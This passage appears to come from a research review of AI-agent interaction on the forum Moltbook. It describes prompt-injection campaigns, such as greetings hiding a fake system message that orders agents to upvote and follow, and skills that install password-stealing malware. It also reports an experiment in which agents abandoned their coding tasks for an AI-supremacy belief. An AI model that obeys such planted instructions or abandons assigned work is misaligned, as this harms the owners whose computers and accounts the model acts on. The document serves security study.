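The difference in votes does not show that agents preferred these topics. Some accounts had very large numbers of manufactured votes, and a few posts with such votes can distort an average. Posts from the first days may also have had more time to collect votes. The similar number of comments suggests that the topics had little effect on whether other agents responded.

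The suggestions are another possible source of invitations. If the site prompts thousands of agents to start a discussion about agent life, some will probably propose groups for agents. Several accounts could make similar proposals within hours without reading one another's posts or being asked to by their owners. Posting times would not reveal the common source, because each agent would post on its own schedule.

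### What the scores say about a population and about one account

To turn the 54.8% into an estimate of human involvement, a researcher would need to know how often the method is wrong. Let *h* be the share of accounts that people really direct, *s* the share of those accounts that score above 1.0, and *f* the share of automated accounts that also do. Then:

0.548 = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

Nobody has measured *s* or *f* on Moltbook. The table shows results for different error rates on automated accounts, assuming that the method catches 80% of human-directed ones.

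| Automated accounts that score above 1.0 (*f*) | Accounts that people direct (*h*) | Chance that an account scoring above 1.0 is human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 72% |
| 50% | 16% | 23% |

The 54.8% figure is compatible with people directing most of the scored accounts or fewer than one in six. The shutdown alone could produce an error rate of 50% if enough frequent posters were active before and after it. The result therefore does not establish that people influenced most accounts, even among those with five or more posts.

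The method is more useful for comparing groups of accounts under the same conditions. For example, a researcher could compare accounts that posted invitations with accounts that did not, using only those that joined after 5 February, when the recommended interval had already dropped to 30 minutes. Skipped visits and sleeping laptops would affect both groups, so a clear difference in CoV would be worth investigating.

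For a single account, a low CoV over dozens of posts is good evidence that a timer triggered them, though the owner may still have chosen the topic or written the text. A high CoV is much weaker evidence of human direction. The account that founded the Church of Molt posted very irregularly, which could make human direction very likely or fairly unlikely, depending on the error rate. Even a reliable score can't show whether a person ordered a particular invitation.

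Researchers could measure the error rates by recruiting owners who are willing to share their OpenClaw transcripts, and checking each account's category against them.

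## Whether agents responded to one another

An invitation can recruit an agent only if the agent reads it and reacts. Moltbook publicly shows comments but not who has read a post, and several research teams have used the comments to map who answered whom. All found that most exchanges were short and one-sided. Their figures for how often agents answered back differ by a factor of 18, partly because the teams counted different things and had gaps in their data.

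### Three measures in one thread

Suppose an agent called Coral posts an invitation to a new group. Drift, Ember and Flint each comment on the post, and Coral answers only Drift.

Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that run both ways. A link points from the agent that comments to the agent it answers. In this thread, Coral receives a link from each of the other three agents and links back only to Drift, which makes four links in total. The two links between Coral and Drift are mutual, so reciprocity is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

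Depth is a comment's distance from the post. The first three comments are at depth 1 and Coral's answer is at depth 2, so three of the four comments, or 75%, are at the shallowest depth. Some researchers count depth from 0 instead of 1.

The duplicate rate is the share of messages whose text exactly matches another message. If Ember and Flint both write "Count me in", two of the four comments are duplicates.

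None of these numbers would change if Ember went on to install the group's skill and Flint did nothing.

### Periods, samples and results

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected data from the site's first three and a half days. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that agents changed one another's behaviour. (*The Moltbook Illusion* is by a different Li.) The table compares their samples with those of four works that also measured other aspects of the site.

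| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Result on interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | Reciprocity 19.7%; 93.5% of comments unanswered |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | Reciprocity 4.1%; 88.8% of comments at the shallowest depth |
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | Commenting on a post did not shift an agent's later posts towards it |
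| Li | 14 days to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | Reciprocity 1.09%; 93.8% of comments at the shallowest depth |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | Reciprocity 3.3%; 85.6% of commented threads flat |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January to 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 13.2% of threads with 25 to 99 comments flat |

### Why the reciprocity figures differ

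Li's figure is the lowest, partly because of how Li defines a link. Holtz counts an answer to a comment as a link, but Li counts only comments on another agent's post. Coral's answer to Drift is not a link under Li's definition, because Drift wrote a comment, not a post. This lowers reciprocity in the example from 50% to zero, even though the two agents had a conversation.

Missing comments lower the figure further. For a mutual pair to appear in the data, the researcher must have collected a comment in each direction. If comments are missing at random and each link rests on a single comment, then:

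observed reciprocity = true reciprocity × share of comments collected

Li collected 11.6% of the comments made in the period. On these assumptions, an observed 1.09% would correspond to a true value of 9.4%. Of the comments Li did collect, 39% also had a blank author field, so they could not form links.

The 4.1% needs the same correction. Li and colleagues had collected about 1.25 million comments by 5 February, so the 345,580 that Zhang, Mei and colleagues used were at most slightly more than a quarter of the total. Corrected for the missing comments, their figure would be about 15%. These estimates are rough, because comments were probably not missing at random, but they suggest that agents answered back more often than the reported figures indicate.

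Holtz's data have fewer gaps. They end at midday on 31 January with 115,031 comments, while Li and colleagues had about 136,000 by the end of that day. The best estimate is therefore that about one link in five was mutual in Moltbook's first days, when the famous calls to join appeared.

Activity was very uneven. The average agent in Holtz's data had replied to 11.7 others, but the median agent had replied to only one. A few very busy accounts wrote much of what looked like a response from many agents.

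Several of these works report lower reciprocity on Moltbook than on sites for people, but some of these comparisons use different measures. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% for Moltbook with 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts accounts that follow each other. Following takes one click and lasts until someone undoes it, while a mutual link on Moltbook requires each agent to write something to the other.

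### Flat threads and absent authors

Two results on thread shape seem to contradict each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads with comments were flat, meaning no comment received a reply. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found only 13.2% flat.

The two teams looked at threads of different sizes. A thread with a single comment is necessarily flat, and the median thread in the first collection had just two commenters. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured threads with 25 to 99 comments, where agents had many more chances to reply to a comment. They left out threads with 100 or more comments, which are only 0.49% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments, so the shape of the site's largest discussions remains unmeasured.

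Threads also look flatter than they were in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data because their main crawl captured only some of the nested comments. They later collected full threads for 7,243 busy posts.

Posts drew large audiences, but the agents in them mostly addressed the post's author. The deepest comment was typically three steps from the post, and this hardly changed as threads grew. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that width, the largest number of comments at any one depth, grew almost in proportion to a thread's size, while depth grew only with its 0.1 power. A thread with ten times as many comments would be about 1.26 times as deep.

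In 91.4% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, the agent that wrote the post never commented. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads. If an agent replied to an invitation with a question, the agent that posted the invitation would therefore rarely have answered.

The most likely reason agents were absent from most of their own threads is that Moltbook's checklist for them, heartbeat.md, had no step for checking replies to their own posts until about 1 March. Nothing in an agent's routine brought those replies into its context, so its failure to respond need not mean it lacked interest. The redesign added this step, but in the four days of data that follow, the share of threads with the original poster present went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Many agents may not have adjusted by then.

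### Whether comments addressed the post

Zerhoudi and colleagues also checked whether comments were related to the posts they answered. They used a language model trained on human debates to sort pairs of messages. It classified 34.2% of comments as supporting the post, 1.3% as rephrasing it, 0.01% as disagreeing with it, and the other 64.6% as having no argumentative connection to it.

Comments among the 64.6% can still be relevant. "Count me in" is exactly the reply that a recruiter hopes for, but a classifier of arguments would have no good category for it because it neither supports nor disputes a claim. The near absence of disagreement is more informative, since anyone recruiting on a human forum would expect some mockery and counterargument, and an invitation on Moltbook met almost none in public.

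The researchers also report that comments shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post, though elsewhere they give 0.69%. The measure divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both combined. If a post has 100 different words and a comment has 20, five of which also appear in the post, the score is 5 out of 115, or 4.3%. A short reply to a long post will therefore score low even if it is relevant.

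### Copied messages and a misplaced citation

Exact copies made up 34.1% of all messages in Holtz's data. Seven texts accounted for 16.1% of everything on the site, including an advertisement for a Trump-themed memecoin that appeared 2,050 times. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 51.2% of comments were duplicates by 5 February. The most common duplicate, a meditation from an account called botcrong, appeared 10,637 times.

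Li cites Lin and colleagues for the findings that over 93% of comments received no reply and about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. These figures almost certainly come from Holtz, who measured 93.5% and 34.1% and also wrote of "viral templates". Zerhoudi and colleagues say Lin's team studied the topics around which communities formed.

The 93.5% is easy to confuse with Li's 93.8%, which is the share of comments made directly on a post. The numbers are close because every nested comment answers another comment, so if few comments get answers, few comments are nested.

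Duplicates matter for recruitment because an agent that had adopted an idea would normally put it in its own words. Holtz compared random pairs of the remaining, unique messages and found that only 0.20% of pairs shared more than half their words. He concludes that accounts copied the popular texts word for word and did not adapt them. Such copying is more consistent with scripts posting fixed text than with agents that had adopted an idea.

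However, the comparison would miss a small movement. If 100 agents had each paraphrased the same creed, they would form 4,950 similar pairs among roughly 3.6 billion possible pairs, and a random sample would almost certainly include none of them. An install command is also a special case because an agent passing it on has to copy it exactly.

### How agents found one another

Li examined 67,836 first contacts, each being the first time that one particular agent commented on another's post.

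| How the first contact came about | Share |
|---|---|
| Through a new post with fewer than 10 upvotes | 85.9% |
| Through a post with 10 to 99 upvotes | 12.8% |
| Through a mention by name | 0.8% |
| Through a post with 100 to 999 upvotes | 0.5% |
| Through a post with 1,000 upvotes or more | Under 0.1% |

Li concludes that agents responded to whatever the feed showed them and did not seek out particular partners. If so, an invitation's success depended on luck and timing, and hardly any agents met through the famous posts with very high vote totals.

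These categories don't distinguish agents that were recruiting from agents that were only reading the feed, though. The Church of Molt's call had asked members to answer other agents' questions about memory or purpose. A member that did so would usually have commented on a new post with few upvotes, which Li's method would count as discovery through the feed. The 0.8% covers only recruiters that addressed an agent by name, and private messages are not included.

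Invitations also had little time to draw responses. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured how fast a post's comment count grew in each half hour, relative to the comments it already had. In their fitted curve, relative growth was about one seventeenth as high at ten hours as at one hour. Most posts were inactive within a few hours. In the site's first days, when the recommended interval between visits was four hours, a typical agent had one or two chances to see an invitation while others were still responding to it.

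### Whether contact changed what agents posted

Replies alone do not show that agents took up one another's ideas, so Li and colleagues tested whether contact changed the content of agents' later posts. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so posts about similar things have similar numbers.

Their most relevant test asked whether an agent's posts moved closer to a post it had commented on. For each comment, they calculated:

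influence = average similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to the target − average similarity of its previous 20 posts to the target

If an agent commented on a call to join the Church of Molt and then took up the religion, its later posts should resemble the call more than its earlier ones did, giving a positive result. To allow for topics that were popular across the whole site, the researchers repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Both sets of results centred on zero and largely overlapped.

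The researchers also tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the popular ones. The agents' posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

The result on votes says little about persuasion, because an agent can respond to votes only if it sees them, and its routine did not send it back to its own posts. The result on comments is stronger evidence that ordinary contact did not convert agents. It has three weaknesses:

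- An agent needed about 40 posts to supply both sets of 20, but the average author in the data had written 7.5. The test therefore describes unusually prolific accounts, many of which may have been scripts.
- It averages over a very large number of comments. If one comment in 100 had raised similarity by 0.20, the average would have moved by only 0.002.
- Agents read posts without commenting on them. Some of the random posts used for comparison may have influenced the agent too, which would hide an effect of reading.

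Li and colleagues also posed as newcomers. They published 45 posts in five submolts asking which accounts to follow, which posts to read or what the community was about. Only 15 received any comment. Five of these received comments that named an account or a post, and one received valid recommendations.

Two thirds of the researchers' questions went unanswered, which was normal for the site if they were posted after 5 February. In the week after that date, only 32.0% of all posts received a comment. The answers they did get are more informative. Hardly any account tried to recruit the questioner, even though a newcomer asking what to read and whom to follow is an easy target for anyone seeking members.

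No lasting leaders emerged either. Li and colleagues ranked the accounts by PageRank for each day and found that the top accounts kept changing. eudaemon_0, the advocate of private channels, received the most comments over the whole period, but its 4,462 comments were only 0.24% of the total.

### The four super-commenters

Comment counts can be misleading. In Li's data, four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February.

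The accounts often commented on the same posts. There were 877 posts with comments from at least two of them, and the median gap between these comments was 12 seconds. Three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Nearly all the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes. The accounts commented about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

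Their share of the site's comments is less certain than it looks, because three collections give very different totals.

| Account | Zhang, Mei and colleagues | Li | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnronEnjoyer | 26,018 | 46,074 | 166,624 |
| WinWard | 31,740 | 40,219 | 164,272 |
| MilkMan | 19,134 | 30,970 | Outside the top ten (31,238 at most) |
| SlimeZone | 19,975 | 14,136 | Outside the top ten (31,238 at most) |
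| All comments in the data | 345,580 | 405,707 | 1,836,711 |

In the largest collection, the four wrote between 18% and 21% of all comments. That is still a very large share, but the 32.4% figure partly reflects which comments Li collected.

A single script can use such accounts to make a post look popular. It fetches the newest posts from Moltbook and comments from each account in turn. An agent that later fetches one of these threads receives several replies under different names, with nothing to indicate that they share a source. If the post is an invitation, it now seems to have attracted interest. The agent that wrote the post may also mistake the script's comments for replies from several agents, if it checks them at all.

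High vote counts can also make it look as if agents responded to a post. Zhang, Mei and colleagues list the four highest-scoring posts on the site, and three of them are by EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. The titles promised agents awakening and autonomy, and the scores ran from 585,886 to 730,708. The same data contain only 27,269 agents, so these totals cannot come from genuine votes alone. A post in m/security had described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once.

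After 5 February the four accounts almost disappeared, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%. This may help explain why the proportion of posts with at least one comment fell so steeply at the same time, since some earlier posts had probably received comments only from these accounts.

Li first states that one person ran all four accounts. The timing suggests that the accounts were connected in some way. If two unrelated programs had reached each post after random delays averaging 12 minutes, their comments would typically have landed about eight minutes apart, not 12 seconds. But programs run by different people could also produce short gaps if they were set to check the same feed at the same moments.

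The wording of the comments doesn't establish whether one operator ran all four accounts. Li expected a single operator's comments to be repetitive, but each account's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. Li therefore allows for several operators, or for one who deliberately varied the text. Comments by different members of the group had a similarity of 0.160, so they were about as alike as comments by the same member. A single program supplying all four accounts would produce this result, but with texts this varied, four separate programs might too.

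Smaller groups were common. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical texts or matching hours of activity, in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. One group of numbered names included 141 accounts. Matching hours are weak evidence, because unrelated agents whose half-hour timers happen to start together will always be active together. Identical texts from numbered accounts are harder to explain innocently, and many of these texts were token-minting posts.

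### Imitation or interaction

Early reactions to Moltbook largely accepted that the agents had formed a society. Musk mentioned the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control, and Andrej Karpathy called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Karpathy later described it as a dumpster fire and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. Simon Willison, The Economist and MIT Technology Review favoured the explanation that the agents were replaying patterns from their training data. Scott Alexander thought it was hard to distinguish imitating a society from having one.

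Moltbook did not sustain its early activity, but one website cannot refute Musk's remark, which concerned AI as a whole. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting at least two days before 9 March, although some may have been between visits. The volume of spam and copied text fits Karpathy's second reaction better than his first.

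The training-data explanation accounts well for what the agents wrote about. In Holtz's data, 68.1% of unique messages contained a word related to identity. The word list inflated that figure by including "think", "feel" and "experience", but "consciousness" alone appeared about 62 times per 1,000 messages. Models trained on a lot of fiction about AI would probably write like this when told they are AIs on a forum for AIs.

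Training data explains the agents' behavior less well. Models trained on Reddit threads should reproduce long exchanges and quarrels, but Moltbook had few of either. The instruction files better explain the missing replies, since they directed agents to the feed rather than back to their own threads. Other patterns did resemble those on human sites, such as a few popular posts dominating and attention fading quickly. These patterns can arise wherever many accounts choose from a ranked list, so they support neither explanation.

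Zhang, Mei and colleagues also argue for imitation on the grounds that the agents who discuss consciousness most interact least, but their own table contradicts this. The quarter of agents that used the most identity language had 22.1 partners on average, which was fewer than the next quarter's 35.4 but more than the 18.0 of the quarter that used the least.

Alexander's point holds for single acts but is weaker for the site as a whole. A society whose members influence one another should show signs that a mere imitation would not, such as shared leaders and changes in behaviour after contact. Li and colleagues looked for both and found neither. The distinction between a real society and an imitation matters much less for a single agent. Even if a model installs a skill only because a character in such a story would join, the skill is still installed on its owner's computer.

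The measurements make some kinds of recruitment unlikely. If agents had commonly persuaded one another through long public discussions, threads would be deeper and more authors would answer questions. If a movement had converted a large part of the site, the agents that engaged with it should have posted differently afterward.

A single post can recruit an agent without any conversation or relationship. An agent that fetches an invitation, runs the command in it and never comments would not appear in any measure of reciprocity or depth. Recruits that do comment could also go unnoticed because they may be so few. If all 42 early converts to the Church of Molt had exchanged comments with its founder, those exchanges would account for at most 84 of the 70,145 links in Holtz's data, or about 0.1%.

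## Prompt injection and harmful instructions in posts

An agent can run the command in an invitation even if nothing about the group it joins attracts it. The model may have treated the command as an instruction, which is what someone who writes a prompt injection wants.

Invitations and prompt injections are easy to confuse because in both, a stranger writes text to get an agent to act, and the model reads it alongside the owner's instructions. Moltbook made the confusion worse because its instruction files contained commands for upvoting posts and following accounts. A stranger who wrote a post in the same format was imitating instructions the owner had approved.

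### A harmless example

Suppose an agent posts this invitation:

> The Tidepool Library is a shared list of free public-domain novels. If your owner reads fiction, it could save you both some searching. To join, reply with the title of a novel.

An agent whose owner loves Victorian novels, according to its USER.md file, replies "Middlemarch" because the list would be useful to her. If the file had described someone who reads only engineering manuals, the agent would have had no reason to join.

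Now suppose the author adds an order for every agent to reply with a title and makes it look like a notice from Moltbook's operators. Another agent obeys and also posts "Middlemarch", although its owner never reads fiction. The agent would have obeyed the same order in a post about fishing. The order is a prompt injection even though obeying it does no harm.

Two agents may post identical comments in a thread even though one joined for the reason given in the post and the other obeyed the post's order to join. A researcher with copies of both agents' files could tell which was which by showing each agent the post again, once without the reason and once without the order. Each agent should no longer join when the part it acted on is removed.

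An invitation can include a command without being a prompt injection. The Church of Molt openly published its install command, and an agent could consider the theology before running it. Other posts combined argument with pressure. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) describes an account named after Adolf Hitler that told agents their hesitation was only trained compliance, then gave them a command for following the account.

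### What the percentages count

Riegler and Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, looked for instructions embedded in posts to manipulate the agents reading them. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for any wording that might prompt an action. The table compares both studies' results with two broader counts.

| Source | What it counts | Method | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
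| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with embedded instructions for agents | Not described, probably a text search | 506 of 19,802 (2.6%) |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | Seven types of attack in posts and comments | Text patterns | 15,915 of 483,065 (3.3%) |
| *When Agents Talk* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | Language model and manual checks | 41,793 of 228,684 (18.3%) |
| Manik and Wang | Posts with action-inducing language | Word list | 7,173 of 39,026 (18.4%) |

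None of these works reports how much of the flagged text was harmless. In Manik and Wang's count, a very large share probably was, because their word list includes "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and a single match was enough. But most posts of any length contain at least one of these words, so 18.4% is puzzlingly low. The matching may have been stricter than the paper describes.

The similar figure in *When Agents Talk* is a coincidence. The security firm 10a Labs had a language model sort posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. About 70% of the flagged posts were in the manipulative category, which covers love-bombing, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. The firm's experts checked about 400 posts across all categories and disagreed with the model most often about this one. They warn that it may include too many posts. A fervent Crustafarian sermon could be classed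 as manipulative even if it contained no request or instruction.

Only 3,378 posts (1.48% of the total) were explicitly malicious, and a security expert reviewed them. Some of these posts were not instructions. One of the largest groups, about 180 posts from two accounts, consisted of false predictions that civilisation would collapse.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues cite the m/security post about Moltbook's voting flaw as an example of prompt injection. An agent could have run its code, but nothing in their description suggests that the poster disguised the code as an order. Pattern searches also cannot distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes it.

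They classed 3.7% of the attacks as prompt injection and 31.9% as social engineering, meaning manipulation through appeals to ideas such as liberation from human control. They conclude that social engineering works better. But these percentages measure how often people or agents tried each method, not how often it worked. They also cite the fact that posts using social engineering had the site's highest scores, but manufactured votes could explain those scores.

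The 2.6% figure is the closest of these to a rate of prompt injection, but it depends on the definition and the sample. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an unreviewed student paper, reports 10.07% with a wider definition and a larger sample.

### One operator's flood of posts

Much of the injected text probably came from one person. *When Agents Talk* identified two spam campaigns, both run on 31 January from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. In one, the accounts posted the slogan "Karma for Karma" 5,295 times. In the other, they posted 1,884 friendly greetings that hid a fake system message with instructions for agents to upvote and follow. The greetings peaked at 1,018 posts in one minute.

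10a Labs thinks a single operator probably controlled both accounts. Riegler and Gautam report that thehackerman's hidden instructions told readers to follow Hackerclaw, which is further evidence for this.

The greeting campaign alone had more than three times as many injected posts as the 506 that Riegler and Gautam found on the whole site. Their data stopped on the day of the campaign and included only 60 posts by thehackerman, so they must have missed most of it. A sample taken a few hours later could have shown a much higher rate of injected posts even if other accounts had behaved the same way.

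The two campaigns also affect the 18.3% figure. If the classifier flagged all 7,179 posts, one operator produced, in one afternoon and evening, about a sixth of the harmful content from the seventeen days.

Riegler also says that people instructed the two most prolific manipulators, thehackerman and the account named after Hitler. "This is not something the agents came up with on their own," he says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. The identical posts make human instruction very likely for thehackerman. The evidence is weaker for the other account. It wrote 17 of the 28 comments containing API commands, but an agent with a provocative persona file could have written those without further orders.

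SecurityWeek reports that the identity security firm Permiso also found agents with instructions to use prompt injection on other agents. Some told other agents to delete their accounts, while others promoted coins or claimed false authority. An agent would rarely have a reason to delete its account, so if one had done so after reading such a post, injection would have been a better explanation than persuasion.

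Moltbook recorded each account's followers. A sudden rise in Hackerclaw's follower count would have suggested that agents had obeyed the hidden instructions in the greetings, although fake accounts could also have caused it. Neither 10a Labs nor Riegler and Gautam published the count.

### From a post to the owner's computer

A skill can affect everything the agent has access to on the owner's computer, while an upvote affects only Moltbook. 10a Labs found posts that advertised malicious skills as useful tools or as the way to join a project.

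The best first-hand account of a malicious skill is Jason Meller's *From magic to malware* (2026), published by the password manager company 1Password. Meller examined the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, which claimed to add Twitter functions. Its instructions began with a supposed requirement, and following them led to a harmful program. Meller submitted the program to a malware-scanning service, which identified it as software for stealing passwords, browser sessions and access keys from Macs.

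Meller argues that agents and people treat a skill's setup instructions as routine. An agent can therefore install malware by completing what looks like an ordinary installation, without accepting a strange belief or a suspicious offer. An agent that cannot run commands may still recommend the step to its owner, who then installs the malware by hand.

Other investigators found many more such skills:

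- The group OpenSourceMalware found 14 within days, all of which posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. One reached ClawHub's front page, according to Fortune (2026).
- Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* links 199 malicious skills to a single ClawHub user.
- Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for the technology company Cisco, reported malicious code in a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and released a tool for scanning skills.

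These findings show what the skills contained, but not how many computers they infected. A high download count is not a reliable sign of victims either. Okta's *Agents run amok* describes a test in which Jamieson O'Reilly put a harmless skill on ClawHub and artificially raised its download count. The skill contacted his server when it ran. Many users then downloaded it, so a faked count can attract real downloads.

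The evidence of a connection to Moltbook is also incomplete. Meller found the Twitter skill while browsing ClawHub, and an owner could have found it the same way. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* notes that some skill collections advertised on Moltbook contained malware. To prove that a post led to an infection, an investigator would also need a transcript showing that the agent read the post and then installed the skill.

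### Warnings from other agents

Some agents recognised attacks and warned others. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that told a story about an abusive owner and claimed to be publishing the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. The story drew readers to the account, whose other posts contained hidden instructions for transferring funds. Several commenters explained the trick and told agents not to process the posts.

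Zhang, Mei and colleagues measured how common such warnings were. Of the replies to posts they classed as attacks, 7.5% were defensive, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy. Most of the rest were neutral.

The 4.9% is not the success rate of the attacks, because these figures describe what agents wrote, not what they did. Some "compliant" replies may also have been polite agreement with a post that the detector had wrongly classed as an attack.

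Manik and Wang compared replies to posts with and without action-inducing language. Posts with such language received a larger share of warnings and slightly fewer endorsements, though most replies to both kinds of post were neutral. Manik and Wang see this pattern as an early form of social regulation among agents.

The evidence for this is weak because replies were counted as warnings if they contained keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky". If a post explained how agents should protect their access keys, a reply agreeing that exposed keys are unsafe would count as a warning against the post. Posts with instructions are more likely to discuss security, so their replies would contain more of these words even if no agent objected.

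The sample also had only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts. When the site had 44,091 posts, its own counter showed 232,813 comments, so the sample probably included only a small fraction of the replies. It could have missed many warnings, and its comments may not have been typical.

Even a good warning may have come too late to help an agent that acted on a post immediately, since it might never have opened the comments. Warnings were most useful to agents that read the whole thread before deciding.

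### Tests on live agents

The security company Zenity tested whether posts could get other owners' agents to act (Zenity Labs, *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*). The researchers first saved copies of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with their own text, and had their test agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus, read the altered feed. They recorded whether each agent ignored the post, upvoted it, commented or followed a link.

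The agents mostly ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded more often to stories, open questions and posts about agent settings. This contradicts Gautam's remark in the Simula article that agents "do what they are told", at least for these models. Some owners used cheaper or older models, which may have been easier to hijack.

The researchers then posted on Moltbook about a supposed "agent mesh", a project to help agents coordinate, and linked to a site they controlled. They used several accounts and upvoted their own posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers, and 19 comments from other accounts. In less than a week, the site received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries.

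This is the strongest evidence so far that posts on Moltbook led agents with different owners to act. The count of 1,000 is uncertain because an agent can change its address and several agents can share one. The posts were public, so people and web crawlers could also have followed the link, and Zenity does not explain how it ruled them out. Still, people and crawlers are unlikely to account for all of the traffic.

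Curiosity is a better explanation for many of the agents' visits than Zenity's, which is that they were following its instructions. The posts that worked offered an interesting project rather than an order. The researchers misled these agents about the project but did not take control of them. Opening a link was also a small act, and an agent that did so might still have refused to install anything or change its files.

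Some agents then published their own versions of the posts. Zenity gives three examples, which may be attempts to invite other agents, though an agent could copy an interesting topic without having joined the project.

A Tenable researcher who posed as a bot had less success. The researcher posted simple requests for information and a command for agents to run. Tenable reports "minimal success", although some agents revealed information. The attempt was small and informal, so it does not show that agents generally resisted commands. Together with Zenity's laboratory results, though, it suggests that an obvious command from a stranger usually failed with current models.

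### Evidence of real harm

None of these investigations confirms that a Moltbook post caused an agent to steal funds, leak a secret or install malware. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out instructions, and 10a Labs did not try to measure compromise. Zenity says nobody had verified whether the attacks it observed had succeeded. The Tenable researcher saw no sign that bots were being hacked in bulk.

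A theft could easily have gone unnoticed, because the evidence would be on the owner's computer and the owner might not connect a stolen password with a post. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against widespread, obvious damage than against occasional theft.

Brach and colleagues found API keys, passwords and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets in Moltbook posts and comments. If genuine, these gave strangers access to the owners' accounts. But the researchers did not trace any of them to a prompt injection, and an agent may have revealed a key while asking for technical help. Some may have been fake, like the key in the revenge story, which an attacker could have invented to attract readers.

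### Persuaded, deceived or commandeered

An agent that joins a group after a prompt injection has done more than reply, so joining still counts as uptake, but it does not show that another agent persuaded it. A group could gain thousands of members this way without any agent finding its ideas attractive, and a rival group could have gained the same members with the same injection.

Deception differs from prompt injection because a deceived agent still responds to a reason, even if the reason is false. For example, an agent might join a fake book club because its owner likes novels. Its membership is evidence that agents can be persuaded, but not that they support the founder's real aim.

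A membership list can also include people posing as agents. When the Tenable researcher posted in m/general as a bot, the first reply was an invitation to "Join our Church" by running an install command, and the researcher's account joined. The church was very probably the Church of Molt. Its register would then have listed a new member, with a different owner from the inviter's, soon after an invitation, even though the church had not recruited an agent.

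An agent's later behaviour may not reveal how it joined, because a creed in SOUL.md works the same way whether an injection put it there or the agent added it after careful thought. An agent that was never persuaded of the creed may still defend it convincingly and invite other agents to adopt it, and those invitations could persuade them.

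## Whether an invitation can spread from agent to agent

It is hard to tell whether agents recruited on Moltbook then recruited others, because outsiders cannot see the files where a recruit may have saved an instruction to do so. Papadopoulos and colleagues, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic, therefore ran their own agents and examined the agents' files.

The researchers use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. They call such agents "infected" and each passage from one agent to the next a "hop". Because the researchers had selected their messages for how well they spread, the results show what an unusually effective message can do. An ordinary invitation would probably spread less well.

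### Six agents on a coding project

In one setup, six agents worked in a shared workspace with a list of programming tasks. Five were ordinary coding agents that could write files, run commands, keep notes in MEMORY.md and message one another. The sixth could only send messages and was instructed to hold a belief and spread it. Each agent had 30 turns.

The researchers tested four kinds of belief:

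- concern for the welfare of whales
- concern for the welfare of AI systems
- the supremacy of one country
- the supremacy of AI over people.

At the end, the software warned the five coding agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them one more turn to save what was important to them. A language model then scored each MEMORY.md from 0 to 3 for signs of the belief, and only a score of 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to adopt the cause as its own, for example by building a tool for whale conservation.

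The researchers had also tried to judge from the agents' conversations whether they had adopted the belief, but some agents played along without adopting it. Counting enthusiastic replies on Moltbook may overestimate recruitment for the same reason.

In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the agents quickly took up the cause of whales. They wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no access to email. One agent that had started with no interest in whales passed the invitation on by sending others messages about the project.

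In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents abandoned their tasks for the cause of AI supremacy and wrote its principles into files. Agents in such runs often discussed converting or removing others that had not joined, but they rarely took more harmful actions.

These runs are better evidence that agents can be recruited than that recruits then recruit others, because the original agent did much of the spreading itself. In a variation, the original agent could message only one agent, which could then reach the rest. Adoption was low because the belief usually didn't get past that agent.

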